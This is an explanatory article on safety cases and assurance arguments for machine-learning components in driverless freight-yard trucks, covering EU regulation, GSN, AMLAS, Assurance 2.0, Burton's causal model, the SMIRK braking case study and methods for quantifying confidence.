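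A camera network that triggers braking for people and keeps learning would clearly need this assessment. A network whose weights stay fixed after training is a harder case, because the regulation's wording is unclear on whether its behaviour counts as evolving. If the scanner alone performs the safety function and the camera only makes the driving smoother, the category should not apply to the camera.

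The AI Act classes a safety component that uses machine learning as high-risk if EU product law listed in the Act requires a third-party assessment of the product. The duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight (Article 14). The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment software.

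The original Act applied directly to machinery, so one assessment would have covered both laws. The agreement that EU negotiators announced in May 2026 appears to end that direct application and let the European Commission add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. If so, the truck's manufacturer would deal only with the Machinery Regulation, whose existing requirements apply from January 2027 and whose AI requirements could grow later.

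Neither law sets an acceptable number of accidents. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or reduce risks as far as possible given the state of the art. This is closer to ALARP than to a comparison with human drivers. The maker of the yard's trucks could not justify leaving out an effective, affordable radar by showing that the trucks already injure fewer people than human drivers did.

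## The assurance argument for the whole system

Once the yard's operator has chosen a rule for acceptable risk, the engineers must show that the trucks satisfy it. They have a hazard analysis, test results for the camera and the scanner, and perhaps a year of operating records, but none of these is enough alone. An assurance argument connects them into a safety case, like those the UN rules require for driverless road vehicles.

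### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A GSN diagram starts with the top claim and branches down to the evidence.

| Element | Shape | In the freight yard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The truck stops before it reaches a person |
| Strategy (the reasoning) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each hazard |
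| Solution (the evidence) | Circle | Report on the braking tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Daylight, speeds of up to 20 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Staff clean the scanner window every day |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why it makes sense to argue hazard by hazard |

A diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet. Reviewers can therefore see at a glance which claims lack evidence.

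A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) doesn't show whether the evidence is good. A circle labelled "braking tests" looks the same whether the engineers tested on wet ground or only on dry asphalt. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN gives little guidance on judging evidence, and that companies sometimes use it to document decisions they have already made.

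### The yard truck's argument

The top claim is that the 50 trucks are acceptably safe for people in the yard when operating in daylight at up to 20 km/h. It depends on six supporting claims, all of which must be true.

| Claim | Main evidence | Premise most open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have identified the hazards | Hazard analysis, including STPA | Someone thought of every dangerous situation |
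| The severity of accidents is limited | Speed limit, staged software updates | A slower truck does less harm |
| Dangerous misses are rare enough | Test results and operating records | The camera and scanner fail independently |
| The fallback stops the truck in time | Braking tests | The brakes work as well as they did in the tests |
| The camera detector is good enough for its share of the work | Tests of the detector | The test pictures represent the yard |
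| The operator will notice if an assumption stops being true | Event log | The log contains the events that matter |

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, though a single missing hazard, such as the worker lying under a truck, would show that it isn't. Even a slow truck can kill at the loading dock, so the premise about severity is false there and the operator has to rely on the other claims. Shared causes of failure would make double misses 20 times as frequent.

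The fallback depends on how well the truck can brake on the ground beneath it. At 20 km/h, with braking at 2.5 m/s², a truck needs 8.4 m to stop, and its scanner can measure a person in dark clothing up to 10 m away. If rain reduces the braking to 1.5 m/s², the truck needs 12.5 m and hits the person.

The log records a missed person when the scanner brakes for someone the camera did not report. If both devices miss a person who then walks away unhurt, the log has no entry for an event that would show that the two devices fail together. The operator needs a separate source for these events, such as cameras on the yard's lamp posts or reports from workers.

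### Methods for building the argument

Four widely discussed methods cover different parts of such an argument.

| Method | Subject |
|---|---|
| AMLAS | The learned component |
| SACE | An autonomous system in its surroundings |
| UL 4600 | A complete autonomous product |
| Assurance 2.0 | The reasoning itself, including explicit doubts |

AMLAS comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

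1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it, including with data that played no part in training.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a GSN pattern, a reusable piece of argument that engineers fill in with their own evidence. The first pattern contains an explicit assumption that the system's engineers gave the component the right requirements. If the yard's engineers require only that the detector find upright people, they can complete every stage and still have a detector that misses kneeling workers. Hawkins and colleagues therefore warn against using AMLAS without other standards.

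AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is a companion method to AMLAS from York. It starts with the system's surroundings and the decisions the system makes in them, and includes what happens when the system leaves its operating domain. For the yard, it would address most of the claims about hazards and fallback that AMLAS does not cover.

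UL 4600 is an American standard that lists topics for the safety case of an autonomous product, including maintenance and the people around the product. It does not prescribe a design or set a permitted number of accidents. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) cites an interpretation of UL 4600 in which product development is based on the safety case. ISO 26262, by contrast, can give the impression that the safety case should be finished just before release, although the standard allows engineers to revisit earlier work.

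Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters", or explicit reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater for the yard would be "spray blinds the camera and the scanner at once". The engineers have to refute it, change the design, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They aim for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn.

Assurance 2.0 also restricts each step of reasoning to one of five types. Engineers can make a claim more concrete, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, support it with a calculation, or attach evidence to it. Chen and colleagues object that the method has no standard way to split a claim, so engineers can overlook whole topics. They propose going through each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes omissions less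 likely, but engineers still have to think of specific dangerous situations themselves, such as a worker being under the truck.

### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how a weakness in the specification, data or model leads to a dangerous failure. The example of the kneeling worker illustrates each step.

| Step | In the yard | Possible countermeasure |
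|---|---|---|
| Cause | No requirement mentions kneeling people, and the training pictures show hardly any | A wider requirement and new pictures |
| Insufficiency | The detector has not learned to recognise low human shapes | Targeted tests, then retraining |
| Triggering condition | A worker kneels in front of a truck | A marked area for tying down loads |
| Error | The detector reports nobody | A check against the scanner |
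| Failure | The truck does not brake | None left |

Residual errors are those that no later safeguard corrects, and the safety case has to show that they are rare enough.

Burton expresses the safety requirement as a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output of the machine learning system M must satisfy the guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

In the yard, A might be "the picture shows the lane in daylight" and G "the detector reports every person within 10 m". Nobody can check every possible picture, so engineers settle for a high probability that G holds. That probability should weight each input by how often it occurs in operation, but nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so engineers use the failure rate in tests as a substitute.

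The miss rate measured on test pictures can be a misleading substitute for the miss rate in use. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 20,000 on dry days and 1 in 2,000 on wet days. If 10% of the test pictures show wet weather, the measured rate is about 1 in 10,500. In a month when half the encounters happen in the rain, the real rate is about 1 in 3,600, although the detector has not changed.

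Burton combines four categories of evidence:

- the measured failure rate of the machine learning system;
- tests of particular weaknesses, such as whether errors come in clusters;
- the share of errors that safeguards catch in operation;
- improvements in design, such as better data or a narrower operating domain.

The categories affect one another. If a later check can remove most false detections, engineers can train the model to miss fewer people, even if it then makes more false detections. People the model misses are harder to find later, so the model itself has to make fewer errors of that kind.

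### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a learned component, published along with its software and data. SMIRK is an emergency-braking function for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor then rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the picture.

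This monitor, an out-of-distribution guard, uses a second network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar pictures well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object.

#### Requirements and data

The hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking" and which the driver can hardly counteract. The requirements allow the network to miss pedestrians in up to 7% of images within 50 m, but to make false detections in only 0.1% of images within 80 m. A driverless truck could not use the same limits, because no driver would be there to brake.

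The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, without other traffic and with at most one pedestrian, who must be upright and move in a straight line. A kneeling worker would fall outside the domain.

The researchers generated all the pictures in the simulator. They used eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 20 scenarios each. Three of the human figures appeared in the development data, two in the developers' own tests and three in the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model carried out the verification.

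#### Detection results

The verification data contained 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

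The network alone produced too many false detections. The guard solved that problem, but it also increased misses within 50 m almost 18-fold. Within 80 m, it rejected 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, about nine correct for each false one. The ratio is this high partly because 97% of the test images showed a pedestrian.

Of the 2,762 detections that the guard rejected, 2,546 were of the male construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. None of the three figures in the development data wore work clothes, so the guard may have treated his clothes as unfamiliar. The yard's engineers would have to check for this effect before adopting such a guard.

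The written requirement in the last row of the table allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared the results with a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. With the guard, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

#### System tests

The researchers then tested the whole function in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated the scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never braked for the shapes. The car still hit two pedestrians, who started only 15 m and 20 m away. Braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s in one of these cases and barely changed its speed of 16 m/s in the other.

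The component worked correctly in both collisions, so better detection would not have prevented them. There were also too few tests to support a strong claim. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, 25 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 11%. Only four of the scenarios featured the construction worker.

#### What the case does not show

Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They list several limits on their evidence:

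- Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it, so the network saw very few objects that were not pedestrians.
- All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared another, simpler one.
- The guard was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.
- SMIRK works alone, whereas a real car has several assistance functions that share sensors and brakes.

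The safety case for even this minimal function needed 34 documents and other items of evidence. A real yard, with forklifts, loose loads and several people at once, would need a much larger one.

### Work since SMIRK

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable safety case arguments for driving systems based on vision-language-action models, which combine images and language to choose driving actions. These models are harder to divide into components with separate requirements than SMIRK, whose network only has to detect whether a picture shows a pedestrian.

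*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) compares a traffic-sign recognition system with and without a runtime monitor. Without the monitor, wrong classifications could lead the system to assess itself as safe. The monitored system moved to its most cautious state whenever the monitor raised an alarm, including some cases where the classification had been right.

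A false alarm therefore makes the traffic-sign system more cautious but prevents SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian. This difference depends on what the engineers connect to the alarm, so one cannot infer it from the monitor's error rate alone.

### From component tests to a system claim

Burton describes the step from test results to a claim about the system as a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. The yard example shows how large that step can be. Suppose 7 of the camera's 18 misses a year happen in spray, where the scanner fails half the time, and the other 11 happen in clear air, where the scanner fails once in 100 cases. The yard then has about 3.6 double misses a year. A new detector that eliminated all the misses in clear air would reduce the camera's misses by 61% but the double misses by only 3%.

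For this calculation, engineers need to know which misses were caused by spray. With neural networks, they often cannot find the fault behind a miss, so they cannot tell whether the scanner would catch the next miss of the same kind.

With the guard, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images where the pedestrian was within 80 m. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 2.3%, about six times as high, because the misses cluster. The miss rate per image therefore makes the system look safer than it is.

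The requirements can be as poorly supported as the results. Borg and colleagues took their 93% target from an example in AMLAS and checked that it worked for SMIRK. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) criticises an earlier calculation that allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image, because it used a Poisson distribution, a formula for counting rare events, with little justification. If a system needs five detections in ten images to confirm a person, the Poisson formula gives a 1.3% chance of failure at that miss probability, while the more exact binomial formula gives 0.5%. Both formulas assume that the images are independent, and that assumption may cause a larger error than the choice of formula.

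Engineers can avoid part of the problem by arguing that the system contains failures, instead of explaining what causes them. If the scanner stops the truck whatever the camera reports, they don't need to know why the camera missed someone, but they do need to test both devices together to show that an unknown cause wouldn't also make the scanner fail. They can also narrow the operating domain. If the trucks stop work when it rains, the argument no longer depends on knowing exactly how spray affects the network, but the operator loses working hours.

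Burton argues that statistical claims still need an understanding of causes, because a failure rate measured in one set of conditions may not apply in another. With containment, engineers still need to understand the conditions in which the scanner fails, but the scanner is a simpler device that they can examine more thoroughly. Containment is therefore usually worthwhile where such a device exists.

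### Putting numbers on confidence

A GSN diagram does not show how strongly anyone should believe the top claim, so some researchers want to calculate a degree of confidence in it. An assessor rates each piece of evidence and sets how much each claim depends on the claims below it, and software combines the ratings into a value for the top claim.

Supporters see this as a systematic way to examine an argument that would otherwise be judged on overall impression. It could also show which branch most reduces confidence. Critics object that the result may look more precise than the opinions behind it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the yard's six claims and treats them as independent. If the top claim fails whenever one of the six is false, confidence in it is 74%. If each false claim only halves confidence in the top claim, the result is 86%. The evidence is the same in both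 cases, and no test can determine which assumption is right.

Effort is another obstacle. In a survey of practitioners, the extra work was a key barrier to using such methods, and a 2017 review found no empirical evidence that they scale to large arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the work for an argument with 357 claims and pieces of evidence, similar in size to six published cases. They compared three methods:

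- The Bayesian network method assigns a probability to each claim.
- The Dempster-Shafer method separates a judgement from the confidence behind it.
- Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, uses verbal levels such as "skeptical" and "certain".

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
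| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The average case assumes that software supplies default settings for four out of five steps. Diemert and Weber relied on intuition to set the times at 5 minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about reasoning. Decisions about evidence take up 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. If each of those decisions took an hour, the total would be about 134 hours. Diemert works for a company that sells tools for managing assurance cases.

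The study makes the effort easier to discuss, but does not test whether the resulting confidence is correct. An assessor needs more than 5 minutes to find that a guard mostly rejects construction workers, and one who overlooks this will enter too high a number in any of the three methods. Numbers are most useful for things that can be counted, such as misses in a test. When a doubt can't be counted, the operator learns more from a written defeater than from a percentage.

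### Finding problems or confirming beliefs

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and neglect evidence that it is not. One example is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

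The order of work can encourage this bias. Loba and colleagues warn that engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. In the yard, engineers with thousands of pictures of people walking might argue at length that the truck stops for people who are walking. If they started with the claim that the truck stops for anyone in its path, they would more easily notice that they lack pictures of kneeling workers.

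SMIRK provides evidence on both sides. Through the process, the researchers found that the network made too many false detections and that the guard was unreliable at close range, and they changed the design. But they also accepted the large increase in misses because it stayed below a generous limit, and judged one result against a looser limit than the written one. One case can't show how often researchers fix problems this way or judge results this leniently.

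Defeaters are meant to counter confirmation bias by making doubts a required part of the argument. The six cases that Diemert and Weber used contain 99 defeaters on average, so teams do record many doubts, but they may still omit the most important ones, such as a doubt they cannot answer. Chen and colleagues still list this bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

### Independent review

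An independent reviewer has less reason to protect the design. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, in which people from the partner organisations read the documents separately and then compared their findings. The researchers used the overlap between these findings to estimate how much work remained. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers have found 16 different problems, so about 4 remain.

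The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. If both reviewers know software but not how people work in a freight yard, they will overlook the same problems and the estimate will be too low. The operator should therefore include someone who loads trucks among the reviewers.

Review can also miss inconsistencies. The discrepancy between SMIRK's 1% and 3% limits remained in the published paper despite inspections and independent verification. Reviewers need to trace each number from the requirement to the test result, because both documents can look reasonable when read separately.

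### Updating the argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for approving the safety case before deployment and maintaining it throughout the system's life. Kelly earlier described three versions of the safety case: a preliminary one after the requirements, an interim one after the first design, and an operational one before use. Loba and colleagues add a life cycle for the argument itself, with continued monitoring and revision after release.

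They also present the argument as a way to prepare for liability claims. This gives a company a reason to keep the argument up to date, but perhaps also a reason to leave out doubts that a court might read. Regulators can reduce that temptation by treating an omitted doubt as a more serious fault than a recorded one.

After an accident, engineers should identify the premise that failed and withdraw every claim that depends on it until they have new evidence. They can set some limits in advance. The chance of two or more double misses in a year is 1.5% if the yard's camera and scanner fail independently, and 88% if they share causes of failure. The operator could therefore agree to withdraw the claim of independence after the second double miss in a year, whether or not anyone was hurt. The trucks would then work only in dry weather until the engineers had tested both devices together in spray.
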